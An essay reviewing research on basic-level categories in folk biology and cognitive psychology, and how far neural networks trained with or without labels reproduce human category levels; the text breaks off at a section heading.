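A more basic limitation is that a list of names is weak evidence of which level people treat as the default. Most of the large animals and trees in any one place are the only local members of their genus, so the same name serves for both species and genus. A villager with 110 names for kinds of bird may also have a word for birds in general. The bird counts are still good evidence that the boundaries between kinds lie in nature.

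### The argument from usefulness

Eugene Hunn initially supported Berlin, and in *The Tenejapa Tzeltal Version of the Animal Kingdom* (1975) he found that Tzeltal speakers' classification of animals fitted Berlin's principles. By 1982 he was arguing that his colleagues had neglected the practical side of classification. He proposed a "natural core" model instead of a ranked hierarchy covering all of nature. In this model, people classify in detail the organisms that matter in their lives and treat the rest more loosely. On this account, farmers have many names for beans because they eat them.

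Roy Ellen and other critics objected to the hierarchy itself. European scholars inherited the ranked hierarchy from Aristotle by way of Linnaeus, and many ethnographers assumed that the people they studied had one too. An anthropologist who asks "what kind of tree is this?" will collect answers that fit a hierarchy, whether or not the villagers think that way when gathering firewood. Hunn and French (1984) call Berlin's effort pioneering but say that he based his universal principles on limited comparative data.

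Berlin countered the argument from usefulness by pointing out that more than a third of the plants that Tzeltal speakers name have no cultural use, and that the same is true of the Aguaruna of Peru. These plants are not poisonous or otherwise worth avoiding, either. He concluded that people name some organisms simply because they look so distinct.

That rules out the claim that people name only what they use. Usefulness could still explain why they name some plants they don't use, because someone who gathers a medicinal herb needs to recognize the useless plant that resembles it. *Utilitarian/Adaptationist Explanations of Folk Biological Classification* (Hays, 1982) makes the related point that researchers have to look at what people do differently because they draw a distinction, and whether that behaviour benefits them. Hays thought such explanations promising but listed theoretical and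 practical problems to solve first, and counting plants with known uses doesn't solve them.

The two sides disagree less about levels than this history suggests. According to Atran and colleagues, ethnobiologists who otherwise disagree, including Hunn and Ellen, tend to accept that one level best matches the natural gaps between groups of organisms. Usefulness may determine which plants get names, and how finely people divide the ones they grow, without changing the main level, which is that of "oak".

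Janet Dougherty challenged Berlin more seriously in 1978 by arguing that the most salient level itself varies with how much a community deals with plants and how familiar each person is with them. Tzeltal speakers identify common plants at the level of "oak". People in industrial societies have little to do with particular trees, so they lose the most specific categories first, until "tree" is the most specific category they use with ease.

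### "Oak" or "tree"

Rosch and colleagues were surprised to find that students treated "tree" and "fish" as basic. This also contradicted Berlin, whose generic rank would have put the basic level at "maple" and "trout". The main exceptions were very familiar animals such as dogs and chickens, for which the students' basic level matched the generic rank. "Dog", the stock example of a basic-level category, is therefore one of the few living kinds on which Berlin's evidence and Rosch's agree.

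Dougherty's account explains the mismatch, because Berkeley students know dogs well and maples poorly. But Coley and colleagues point out that if the basic level changes with knowledge, it can't simply reflect gaps in nature, since the maples are the same for everyone. One reply is that people can overlook correlations that really exist. This is compatible with structure in the world, but it makes the basic level depend on what the observer has learned to see.

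The mismatch could also come from differences in what was measured. Berlin relied largely on the names people use and the kinds they can identify, while Rosch's group also measured listed attributes, body movements and the overlap of outlines. Neither had asked how people use categories to reason about things they don't know.

### Which level people trust for inference

Coley, Medin and Atran (1997), in *Does rank have its privilege?*, studied that question with American undergraduates and 15 Itza' aged 54 to 80. The privileged level for inference is the broadest category to which people still confidently extend a new fact. For example, if a person learns that tabbies eat some unfamiliar plant, it seems reasonable to conclude that all cats eat it but rash to conclude that all mammals do. If Dougherty was right and the same level is privileged for inference, students should generalize confidently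 up to "tree" and the Itza' only up to the level of "oak".

Coley and colleagues report that students at Northwestern University read statements such as "All trout have enzyme X" and rated from 1 to 9 how likely it was that all fish have it. An interviewer told the Itza', for example, that all green agoutis (a large rodent) can catch a certain heart disease, then asked whether all other agoutis can catch it and, if the answer was no, whether some can. The diseases and enzymes were fictitious or unspecified, so nobody could answer from known facts.

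Both groups extended facts from red oaks to oaks (the generic rank) about as readily as from a variety of red oak to red oaks, but much less readily from oaks to trees. The researchers had expected this of the Itza' but not of the students.

Atran and colleagues repeated the test with 12 Itza' and 21 young people from Michigan, this time varying both the category people were told about and the category they had to judge. They then calculated how much of the variation in people's answers each possible dividing line could explain:

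| Dividing line for the category being judged | Itza' | Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Between kingdom and life form ("plant" / "tree") | 2.2% | 6.6% |
| Between life form and generic ("tree" / "oak") | 37.2% | 19.5% |
| Between generic and specific ("oak" / "red oak") | 1.4% | 0.2% |

The line between "tree" and "oak" matters most in both columns, but confidence was not especially high even below it. When the Itza' learned something about a specific kind, such as the red squirrel, they attributed it to all members of the generic kind 49% of the time.

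Experience did have some effect, in the direction Dougherty would predict. The Michigan participants were more willing than the Itza' to generalize to a whole life form. When told a fact about a specific fish, they extended it to all fish 39% of the time and to all animals 4% of the time. The Itza', who have tended forest trees since before the Spanish conquest, drew an extra distinction between specific kinds of tree and the generic kinds above them. They also generalized to fish as a whole, but apparently because they believe water carries disease, so the choice of property interfered with the test. The samples are small, although the researchers cite earlier work in which any 12 Itza' gave a reliable picture of the group.

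The students trusted "lark" and "sparrow" as guides to which birds share a protein, even though in a separate experiment they could identify most local birds only as "bird". *Knowledge, expectations, and inductive reasoning within conceptual hierarchies* (2004) found the same split between knowledge and inference in five-year-olds, eight-year-olds and adults. They listed many more features for "tree" than for "plant", but their confidence in their inferences rose most between "tree" and "oak".

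Coley and colleagues describe this as a gap between knowledge and expectation. Students know more about trees than about oaks, but they expect to find hidden similarities at the level of oaks. For the Itza', knowledge and expectation probably favor the same level. In 1996 that was still a presumption, because nobody had given the Itza' Rosch's tests.

### Where the expectation could come from

Medin and Waxman describe two explanations for the agreement between cultures. Berlin attributes it to patterns in nature that people everywhere encounter, while Atran attributes it to the kind of mind all people share. Atran argues that people assume from childhood that each generic kind has an essence, a hidden cause that makes its members look, grow and behave as they do. So a child who sees one oak in a picture book assumes that oaks are a kind with much more to discover, without having compared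 hundreds of them.

Atran and colleagues argue that similarity alone cannot produce their results. A similarity-based model of inference could explain a sharp drop in confidence above "oak" or above "tree", depending on where similarity falls most, but the same similarities could not put the students' basic level at "tree" and their inferential level at "oak". Category utility has the same problem because one list of features gives one set of scores. The argument is sound if people use the same features for both tasks, but they may not. Someone might name a plant by its visible shape and judge its enzymes by what they believe about inheritance, and different sets of features can produce peaks at different levels.

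Coley and colleagues offer a simpler explanation of the students' behavior, which is that names indicate the generic rank. English speakers learn that a red oak is a kind of oak, and they hear "oak" as a separate word. Children as young as two expect things with the same name to share properties they can't see. Together, these could lead a student to expect oaks to share such properties without knowing anything about oaks. Atran and colleagues reply that a name can trigger this expectation but can't explain why people have it.

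Their experiments can't distinguish a linguistic boundary from the supposed biological one, because the researchers chose the Michigan categories mainly by the form of their names. Going from "red oak" to "oak" drops a modifier, while going from "oak" to "tree" changes the word, so the two boundaries fall in the same place. Kinds whose names don't contain the generic word, such as the tabby (a cat) and the winesap (an apple), would help to separate them.

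The two explanations lead to different predictions for neural networks. If names mark the basic level, a network trained on text could learn it from the words people use for plants. If the level comes from an inborn presumption about living things, a network trained on good pictures and plenty of text might still lack that presumption, though it could imitate the inferences of people who write about plants.

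### Dog experts and bird experts

The Itza' and students differ in language, age and schooling as well as knowledge of nature, so comparing them can't separate the effects of these differences. Tanaka and Taylor avoided much of this problem by recruiting 12 dog experts and 12 bird experts from local clubs in the United States, each with at least ten years' experience. Nobody was an expert in both fields, so each group served as novices in the other's field.

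In the first experiment, the experts were given a series of names and had two minutes to list the characteristics of the thing each one named. Outside their field, they added many new features when moving from "animal" to "bird" and few from "bird" to "robin", as Rosch's students had. Within their field, they added almost as many at the second step as at the first. The features they added depended on what they do with the animals. Birdwatchers gave an average of about five new habits or habitats for each species, compared with three from the dog experts, while dog experts added details of body parts for each breed.

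The second experiment mixed four dogs and four birds into a set of 86 pictures, which the experts had to name as quickly as possible. In their own field they used the subordinate name 57% of the time, compared with 21% in the other field. In the third, they saw a name and then a picture, and pressed a key to say whether the two matched. Their average times for correct matches, in milliseconds, were:

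| | Subordinate ("robin", "beagle") | Basic ("bird", "dog") | Superordinate ("animal") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog experts on dogs | 608 | 630 | 753 |
| Dog experts on birds | 824 | 737 | 826 |
| Bird experts on birds | 635 | 616 | 704 |
| Bird experts on dogs | 731 | 638 | 665 |

The experts took about 90 milliseconds longer to confirm a subordinate name than a basic one outside their field. Within their field the difference was about 20 milliseconds, with one group faster to confirm subordinate names and the other faster to confirm basic names.

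The groups differed much more in naming. Bird experts used names like "robin" for 74% of the birds, while dog experts used breed names for only 40% of the dogs. Tanaka and Taylor attribute this to the hobbies, since birdwatchers spend their time identifying species, whereas dog people mostly train, groom and breed one or two breeds. Only one of the dog experts had handled the breeds in the pictures. Berlin's ranks suggest another reason, which the experiment can't rule out. "Robin" and "dog" are both generic kinds, so a birdwatcher who says "robin" has moved to the level that Tzeltal speakers use for common animals, while a dog expert who says "beagle" has gone below it.

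Whether expertise moves the basic level depends on how that level is defined. Tanaka and Taylor concluded that expertise makes the subordinate level more accessible without moving the basic level, because Rosch's group had defined the basic level partly as the broadest level at which things have similar shapes, and beagles and collies look as alike to an expert as to anyone else. In *The Expertise of Perception*, Tanaka and Philibert (2022) are more willing to speak of a downward shift, by which they mean that experts recognize things at a more specific level than novices do. The two descriptions are compatible if the first is about the objects' shapes and the second is about how people recognize them.

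Changing the level at which people categorize something by default may not take years of training. Anaki and Bentin (2009), in *Familiarity effects on categorization levels of faces and objects*, found that detailed knowledge about a particular individual can make people identify it as that individual by default, rather than as a member of its basic category. People were also slower and less accurate at confirming the general category of familiar things than of unfamiliar ones. A collie's owner probably has a different default for that dog than for the neighbours' dogs.

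### Tree specialists

Experts on the same organisms can sort them differently. In 1997 Medin, Lynch and colleagues compared how taxonomists, landscapers and parks maintenance workers from the Chicago area sorted trees. The taxonomists and maintenance workers both used physical features but weighted them differently, while the landscapers grouped trees by their uses in landscape design. All three groups sorted the same trees, so these differences can't come from the trees. The genus level still had a special status in much of what the experts did, so their jobs affected the larger groups more than the genera.

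The kind of work experts do also affects what they infer. In one problem that Coley and colleagues describe, experts learn of two tree diseases, one that attacks two species of birch and another that attacks a pine and a willow, and judge which of them is likely to affect more other kinds of tree. A pine and a willow have little in common, so a disease that attacks both might attack almost any tree. Taxonomists chose the more varied pair 86% of the time and landscapers 71%, but maintenance workers only 27%. The maintenance workers often argued that birches are susceptible and widely planted, so a birch disease would have more chances to spread.

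The Itza' reasoned in much the same way about mammals, choosing the varied pair 35% of the time, compared with 96% for Michigan students. They also grouped the animals more ecologically. Many put monkeys with other climbers and set the otter apart because it lives in water, while students sorted mostly by size. Neither culture nor amount of knowledge can fully explain these differences, since the taxonomists and maintenance workers were all Americans who knew a great deal about trees.

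Differences also appear within a single category. Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000), in *Tall is typical*, asked 24 tree experts and 20 novices to rate how good an example of a tree each of 48 kinds is. The two groups' ratings differed, and neither group rated the most average kinds, those most similar to all the others, as the best examples, although psychologists often assume that people do. A network's average representation of "tree" may therefore be a poor stand-in for anyone's idea of a good example of a tree.

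Despite this variety, there is a good deal of agreement. When American bird experts, American undergraduates and the Itza' sorted birds from both North and Central America, their groupings were considerably alike, though they also differed systematically. People seem to have some freedom in how they arrange kinds into larger groups, but much less in deciding which birds belong to a single kind, such as vultures.

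### The people and the measure to compare a network with

For chairs, cars and dogs, a researcher can compare a network with ordinary adults and expect most human measures to point to the same level. The measures do not agree on one level for trees, fish and birds. When researchers repeated Rosch's tests with tree experts, birdwatchers and undergraduates, the results for non-biological categories largely held up, but for living things no level met the criteria for a basic level. A network whose similarities drop most sharply between trees and other things resembles American students listing features, while one whose similarities drop most sharply between oaks and other trees is closer to a Tzeltal speaker naming plants. Calling only the first network human-like would treat students as the standard for everyone.

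The usual datasets already reflect a choice about whose categories to use. THINGS dropped the blue jay, which a birdwatcher would probably have kept. A network trained on ImageNet gets labelled examples of far more dog breeds than most people do, so Tanaka and Taylor's dog experts are a fairer comparison for it than Rosch's students.

The basic level a study finds depends as much on the measure as on the people tested. Odd-one-out choices and similarity ratings are closest to Rosch's counts of shared features, and captions record what people call things. None of these measures shows how far people would extend a new fact, which is the human ability closest to generalization in a network. For example, the people from Michigan would mostly apply a finding about rainbow trout to other trout and hesitate over other fish, even if they would call a pictured trout just "fish".

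## Whether networks find human categories without category labels

If the structure of the world determines the basic level, a network that learns from enough data about the world should form categories like "dog" and "chair" without being given their names. Two recent hypotheses make claims of this kind about learning systems in general. Neither is stated in terms of basic levels, so any implications for a preferred level have to be inferred from their details.

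### Natural abstractions and the Platonic hypothesis

The AI researcher John Wentworth set out the natural abstraction hypothesis in 2021. It starts from the physical claim that, for most systems, the information that matters far away is much smaller than a full description of the system. A gas contains a huge number of molecules, but its temperature, pressure and volume capture nearly everything about it that affects the rest of the room. Wentworth adds that such summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought, and that a wide variety of learning systems will learn approximately the same ones. He hoped this would make AI systems easier to direct.

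On this view, a capable image network should contain something that corresponds to "dog". It would count against the hypothesis if such networks did well with categories that nobody could translate into human ones. But the hypothesis doesn't predict that a network will favour "dog" over "animal" or "Dalmatian", since all three summarize information about many distant things. How much detail matters at a distance also depends on who needs the information. A postman may need to know only that there is a dog behind the gate, while a breeder wants to know which kind.

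In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that the representations of neural networks trained with different objectives, on different data and in different modalities (such as images and text) are converging to "a shared statistical model of reality". They give three reasons. Few representations work well for many tasks at once, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. Larger networks are more likely to be able to reach the best representation, if there is one. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, which rules out many complicated alternatives.

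They also derive the convergence mathematically for an idealized world made up of a sequence of events. A contrastive learner in this world receives pairs of observations and learns to tell those that occurred close together in time from those paired at random. With enough data and a suitable representation, the similarity it assigns to observations a and b approaches

similarity(a, b) = log [P(a | b) / P(a)] + constant

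Suppose a dog is present in 1% of all moments, but in 20% of the moments close to when a leash appears. The ratio is 20, and its natural logarithm is about 3. If each event has exactly one picture and one sentence, and each of these belongs to only that event, then any two pictures co-occur with the same probability as their matching sentences. A network trained on the pictures and another trained on the sentences will then learn the same similarities.

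The formula gives a similarity for every pair and singles out no level. If the statistics of the world contain a sharp drop in similarity at the edge of "dog", every capable network should reproduce it, but nothing in the derivation puts the drop there. Taken literally, the formula could even make a dog more similar to a leash than to a wolf. (Contrastive image networks usually train on two altered copies of one photograph, which favours resemblance over association.)

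Networks can also agree with each other without agreeing with people. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, which could push networks towards human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

### Why broad distinctions come first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) make a more specific prediction about category levels in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*. They study deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply numbers by weights and add up the results. The network receives an item, such as a canary, and predicts its properties. After each example, training adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the squared error. The training data include no category names, although a person chooses the list of properties.

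A slightly larger version of their example has four items and seven properties. The canary, salmon, oak and rose all grow. The canary and salmon move, while the oak and rose have roots. Each item also has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals.

A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits this table into modes. Each mode links a pattern across the items to a set of properties that vary with it, and a number called the singular value measures its strength. Saxe and colleagues show that a network with two layers of weights, starting from very small weights, learns a mode of strength s in a time of about

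t = (τ / s) × ln(s / ε)

where τ sets the overall pace of learning and ε is the mode's tiny initial strength. With ε = 0.001, the four modes come out as follows:

| What the mode captures | Strength | Learning time, two layers | Learning time, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all four items have in common | 2.65 | 3.0 τ | 7.9 τ |
| Animals versus plants | 1.73 | 4.3 τ | 7.5 τ |
| Canary versus salmon | 1.00 | 6.9 τ | 6.9 τ |
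| Oak versus rose | 1.00 | 6.9 τ | 6.9 τ |

The two-layer network learns to distinguish animals from plants well before it learns to distinguish canaries from salmon, because each layer's weights change in proportion to the other layer's weights. A mode therefore grows very slowly while both layers' weights are small and then rises steeply, and a stronger mode reaches the steep part sooner. A one-layer network lacks this feedback, so all its modes take about the same time to learn.

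The order of learning also produces temporary mistakes. When the network has learned only the first two modes, its output for "salmon can fly" is 0.5, because half of the animals it has seen can fly. Learning the canary–salmon mode later brings this down to zero. Saxe and colleagues compare these errors to children's false beliefs, such as the belief that worms have bones.

In any data with the branching structure that Saxe and colleagues assume, stronger modes correspond to broader distinctions, so their theory predicts that superordinate categories are learned first. This fits the studies in which infants learned broad categories before narrow ones. It doesn't explain why adults say "dog" rather than "animal", and Saxe and colleagues state that their measure always favours the superordinate level for such hierarchies.

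In the miniature world of two dog breeds, two cat breeds, two car models and two truck models, category utility was highest for the categories "dog", "cat", "car" and "truck". If "living" and "lifeless" count as separate properties, the mode separating animals from vehicles has a strength of 3, and the mode separating dogs from cats has a strength of 2.24. The learning equations contain nothing like category utility's trade-off between predicting many features and having few categories.

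What would give the basic level an advantage is for basic categories to be very unlike each other. In a world shaped like this one, the squared strengths of the two modes are

- animals versus vehicles: n + p + 2h − 4o
- dogs versus cats: n + p − 2h

Here n is the number of properties an item has, p the number it shares with the other member of its pair, h the number it shares with items in the other pair of its half, and o the number it shares with items in the other half. The dog–cat mode is stronger only if h is less than o, that is, if dogs share fewer properties with cats than with trucks. Saxe and colleagues get the same effect by making the similarity between basic categories under one superordinate negative. That condition seems odd for real animals, though it might hold for a learner that attended mainly to the properties on which dogs and cats differ.

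They offer two other explanations of the human preference for the basic level. Psychologists mostly find it in naming tasks with older children and adults, who have had time to learn the finer distinctions. Some names are also used more often than others, which could speed up learning at the level of the more common names.

A network can nevertheless pass through a stage at which its clusters resemble basic-level categories. Putting the miniature world into the equations of Saxe and colleagues gives these cosine similarities at time 2.5 τ: 0.90 for a Dalmatian and a poodle, 0.15 for a Dalmatian and a cat, and 0 for a Dalmatian and a truck. The largest drop is between dogs and other animals. With further training, the similarity of the two dogs falls to 0.45 as the network separates the breeds. The same network can therefore learn "animal" first, have its tightest useful clusters at the level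 of "dog" for a while, and eventually separate Dalmatians sharply from other dogs.

### Image-only networks compared with people

Real image networks are nonlinear and aren't given a list of properties. The closest test of convergence uses self-supervised networks, which learn from photographs without category labels. SimCLR learns to give similar representations to two altered copies of one photograph and different representations to different photographs. A masked autoencoder learns to fill in hidden patches of a photograph. DINO trains one network to match another network's output for a different crop of the same photograph.

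*Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks* (Takahashi, Sasaki et al., 2025) compared 24 trained networks and three untrained ones with human similarity judgments for the 1,854 objects in THINGS. Ordinary representational similarity analysis showed little difference between the kinds of training. Networks trained on ImageNet labels and most of the self-supervised ones correlated with the human judgments at around 0.4, and CLIP networks, which learn to match pictures with captions, at about 0.5. The masked autoencoder was an exception at 0.1.

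A correlation like this can come from broad divisions alone, so the researchers added a harder test. They hid which object each row of the network's similarity table belonged to, then tried to match rows to objects using only the distances. If one row is matched to "dog" and another to "truck", the two should be about as far apart in the network as dog and truck are for people. The method, called Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport, searches for the pairing that minimizes the total squared difference between the human and network distances. The researchers ran the search 500 times for each network.

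| Kind of training | Objects matched to themselves | Objects matched to the right broad category |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures with captions (the better CLIP networks) | about 20% | about 50% |
| ImageNet labels (the better networks) | about 10% | over 40% |
| Self-supervised, best-fitting pairing | chance | chance, about 15% |
| Self-supervised contrastive, most accurate of 500 pairings | at most 1.5% | about 25% |

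The last row overstates the networks' performance, because choosing the most accurate pairing requires knowing the answers. Even so, no self-supervised network came close to placing objects where people place them. Too little data can't be the whole reason, since one of these networks had trained on a billion Instagram pictures.

The same networks did form broad groups. When Takahashi and colleagues clustered the representations and compared the clusters with categories such as "animal", "food" and "vehicle", the contrastive networks scored about as well as those trained on labels. Apparently a network can group most animals together without arranging the animals within that group, or the groups relative to one another, as people do.

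This is some support for superordinate categories without labels, but it is little evidence about basic-level categories such as "dog". The researchers used one picture per object, so they couldn't check whether a network groups different dogs together. The "fine" half of their test measures whether a network relates dogs to 1,853 other kinds of thing as people do, which is a demanding test for a network trained only on pixels. The researchers also point out that the odd-one-out task encourages people to judge by meaning more than by appearance.

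The results differ on the Levels dataset, for which Muttenthaler and colleagues had 473 people pick the odd one out in three kinds of triplet. Five people judged each triplet. The results below are for self-supervised networks that were not later tuned on human judgements. The ceiling is how often one person agreed with the majority of the other four.

| Triplet | DINOv1 | DINOv2 | Human ceiling |
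|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse: three different categories | 52.4% | 57.4% | 61.9% |
| Fine: three pictures from one category | 62.9% | 57.7% | 65.9% |
| Boundary: two from one category, one from another | 90.1% | 89.7% | 89.2% |

DINOv1 is 3 points below the ceiling on fine triplets and 9.5 points below it on coarse ones. Levels uses "fine" differently from Takahashi and colleagues, so this isn't directly comparable with their result, which looks like the reverse. In Levels, all three pictures in a fine triplet come from a single ImageNet class. Three beagles can differ in pose, colour and surroundings, which an image-only network can pick up. Takahashi and colleagues asked how categories such as beagle and truck relate to one another, and they didn't test a DINO network.

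Self-supervised networks don't all share DINOv1's strength on fine triplets either. DINOv2, which trained on more pictures, is 8.2 points below the ceiling on fine triplets and 4.5 points below on coarse ones. With only one network of each kind, it's hard to tell whether the data or the changes in method caused the difference.

Both networks match people on boundary triplets, which is the best evidence here that categories can emerge without labels. They can slightly exceed the human ceiling because it measures how often one person agrees with the majority. But the two matching pictures in each triplet come from the same ImageNet class, so a typical triplet might contain two beagles and a teapot. A network can sort these correctly without grouping beagles with poodles, and Levels has no condition devoted to triplets such as two breeds of dog and a cat.

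### How far vision and language networks agree

The Platonic hypothesis can also be tested without human judgements, by comparing an image-only network with a language model. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they used the image network to find the ten most similar pictures and the language model to find the ten captions most similar to its own, then counted how many items appeared in both lists. Better language models matched the image networks more closely, but the highest score was 0.16 out of 1, or fewer than two shared items in ten, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 is a strong result with some noise or a weak one.

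Their comparisons had some technical problems. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that many similarity measures rise simply because larger networks represent each item with more numbers, and because deeper networks give researchers more pairs of layers from which to report the best match. To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled which captions went with which pictures and used the similarity that remained to set the zero point. After the correction, the apparent convergence in the representations' overall layout largely disappeared. The representations still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those items were.

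In a collection of 1,024 pictures, however, even loosely similar items can be neighbours. If only two of the pictures show cars, they will probably be neighbours for any network that can recognize a car. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) therefore searched for neighbours in much larger collections. With 15 million items, the agreement between an image network and a language model on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. A car's nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose for the image network, but a caption about the same model of car for the language model. Pairs of image networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the greater number of possible neighbours doesn't explain the fall on its own. When the paper counted the nearest 1% of items as neighbours instead of the nearest ten,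 agreement between vision and language stayed stable.

Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of network share coarse structure but have not converged on one representation. That seems right as an objection to the full Platonic hypothesis, but it is a weaker objection to the idea of shared categories. Ten neighbours out of 15 million is a far narrower group than "dog" or even "Dalmatian", and two people might well disagree about which ten pictures are closest to a given one.

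Their analysis of ImageNet pictures with long captions is more relevant to category levels. They broke each network's similarities into components, much like the modes of Saxe and colleagues, and added them back from strongest to weakest. Agreement between vision and language peaked at 0.75 with the top three components and fell to 0.55 with all of them. This would make sense if the strongest components captured broad distinctions, but agreement doesn't fall steadily from broad to narrow. When they averaged the pictures in each class, agreement across classes was 0.79, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of image networks. Within single classes, it reached 77–85% of the level for image networks, compared with 51–58% for all pictures together. Most ImageNet classes also lie below the basic level, so neither comparison isolates basic-level categories like "dog".

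Researchers also dispute whether agreement keeps rising as language models improve. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 models and found that recent ones no longer follow the original trend when ability is measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge. The original trend line predicted the newer models' scores less accurately than guessing their average would have. The trend partly continued on two measures closer to predicting text.

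*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to the captions. Wikipedia captions are often short and noisy, and many barely describe the picture. With detailed captions written by people, 21 language models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had a correlation of 0.66 with their agreement with an image network. The correlation was still 0.59 after a model shortened those captions to about a tenth of their length, so informative wording seems to matter more than length. With Wikipedia captions it was 0.46, and with a set of short machine-written captions it was 0.26, which could easily be chance. Scores on a test of school mathematics showed no significant correlation with agreement even with the detailed captions, which is plausible because knowing what things look like helps little with arithmetic.

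With good captions, agreement rose above 0.3. This was higher than the agreement between the image and text halves of CLIP, which learned from matched pictures and captions, but well below the roughly 0.5 for two networks of the same modality. These comparisons again used ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so they concern fairly broad groups. Still, the shared structure included more than two or three big divisions. On Wikipedia pictures, Herbst and colleagues needed about 100 dimensions to capture most of the agreement, and it collapsed when they compressed the representations much further. That many dimensions could distinguish dogs from cats as well as animals from vehicles.

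The language models had read text in which people call dogs "dogs", so only the image models in these comparisons were trained without category names. The agreement shows that photographs alone contain much of the structure that people's descriptions capture. It doesn't show that a network trained only on photographs would default to the level of category used in those descriptions.

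## How the labels used in training set the level a network learns

Most image classifiers learn from labels, and the labels determine which mistakes are penalized. A standard classifier gets the same penalty for calling a beagle a basset hound as for calling it a truck, because the penalty depends only on the probability it gave to "beagle". Training with breed labels therefore rewards separating one breed from another as much as separating dogs from trucks, whereas training with the single label "dog" doesn't reward telling breeds apart. If the labels set the level of a network's categories, relabeling the same photographs should change the level at which its representations cluster.

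### Replacing breeds with "dog"

In 2015 Wang and Cottrell tested whether a network benefits from learning basic categories first, as children seem to. They relabelled the 1,000 ImageNet classes with 308 basic categories picked with the help of crowd workers. These categories are only roughly basic. "Dog", "bus" and "pillow" fit well, but the list also includes "homopterous insect", "musteline mammal" and "supporting structure", which hardly anyone would say first on seeing a picture.

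The researchers capped each category at 4,000 pictures to keep dogs from dominating, trained AlexNet on the 308 labels, and then trained it further on the original 1,000 classes. In one version, each of the 1,000 classes also started with the output weights learned for its basic category, so all 118 dog classes started with the weights for "dog". Top-5 accuracy is how often the correct class is among the network's five best guesses.

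| Training before the final run on 1,000 classes | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 80.13% |
| The same 1,000 classes | 81.16% |
| 305 other categories, picked at random from the tree | 81.17% |
| 308 basic categories | 81.48% |
| 308 basic categories, with output weights copied | 82.14% |

Half of the two-point gain came from training longer. Basic labels added about 0.3 points, and copying the weights added another 0.7. The copied weights encode which classes belong together, information that neither control had. Wang and Cottrell call the gains small. They also reused the networks' features to classify two other photo collections. The network trained on both levels did best. The one trained only on basic labels was 3.4 points behind on Caltech-101 and 6.8 behind on Caltech-256, but it had also been trained on fewer pictures.

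A network's accuracy is little guide to the level at which it groups things. In *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels*, Peterson, Soulos and colleagues (2018) examined the groupings directly. They used the same 308 labels with a deeper network, Inception v3, and compared its measures of similarity between pictures with people's similarity ratings for all 7,140 pairs of 120 pictures. The network's similarities explained 38% of the variance in the ratings when it was trained with subordinate labels and 57% when it was trained with basic labels.

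They also trained one network on basic labels and then subordinate ones, which reached 41%, and another in the reverse order, which reached 57%. The labels used last apparently mattered more than those used first.

In two-dimensional maps of the representations, dogs formed several clusters for the subordinate network but one tight cluster for the basic network. Peterson and colleagues then used a clustering method to arrange each network's representations into a tree. The basic network's tree had three main branches, for dogs, other natural things and artificial things. Dogs had their own branch because ImageNet contains so many of them.

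The 308 labels were all equally different from one another, with nothing to indicate that a fish and a mushroom have something in common that a car lacks. The split between natural and artificial things must therefore come partly from the photographs. But training on nearly the same photographs with subordinate labels produced no clear tree, so the 308 labels seem to have helped the network learn this split.

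The experiment doesn't quite isolate the effect of labels. Peterson and colleagues downloaded a pretrained network for the subordinate condition but trained the basic one themselves, so other details of training may have differed. The subordinate network was also a weak baseline. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, a different network trained only on subordinate labels matched human ratings about as well as the basic network does. Later results are consistent with this. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested an ImageNet-trained Inception v3 on the Levels triplets, and it agreed with people on about 36% of both the coarse and the fine ones, barely above chance. The jump from 38% to 57% may therefore overstate how much basic labels would help other networks.

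### The "dax" test

In 2007 the psychologists Xu and Tenenbaum tested how far people extend a new word. They showed participants one Dalmatian, three Dalmatians or three dogs of different breeds, called each animal a "dax", and asked which other pictures were daxes. After seeing a single Dalmatian, people often included other breeds. After seeing three, they did so less often, presumably because three Dalmatians would be an odd coincidence if "dax" meant any dog.

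Peterson and colleagues gave their networks a version of this test. They averaged the representations of the example pictures to get a template c, measured the distance d from the template to each test picture q, and computed

g(q) = e^(−n × d(q, c)) / Σ_j e^(−n × d(q_j, c))

where n is the number of examples and the sum runs over all the test pictures. They then divided every score by the highest one, so the best match always gets 1.

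Suppose another Dalmatian is at distance 1 from the template in both networks, and a poodle is at distance 1.5 in the basic network and 4 in the subordinate one. After one Dalmatian example, the poodle scores e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61 in the basic network and e^(−3) ≈ 0.05 in the subordinate one. If three Dalmatian examples give the same distances, the scores fall to 0.22 and 0.0001.

The real networks behaved roughly this way. Every network that was trained with basic labels at some stage extended the word to other breeds after seeing one Dalmatian, and did so less after seeing three. The subordinate network extended it only very weakly. Peterson and colleagues explain this weak bias by saying that breeds look alike, so a network that learns to separate them still picks up some of their similarity. This seems plausible, but part of the bias comes from the formula, which gives every picture a score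 above zero because e raised to any power is positive.

The networks learned the distances, but the researchers supplied the rule that extra examples narrow a word's meaning, because the formula multiplies the distance by n, the number of examples. When Peterson and colleagues left n out, the networks extended the word to other breeds more than people do after seeing three Dalmatians.

More importantly, the test included no animals other than dogs. Xu and Tenenbaum had included other animals, and people mostly applied a new word only to dogs. Peterson and colleagues left them out because their labels covered only two levels. A network that applied "dax" to every animal would have passed. The test therefore shows that basic labels widen generalization beyond the breed, but not that they limit it to dogs.

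### Labels broader than "dog"

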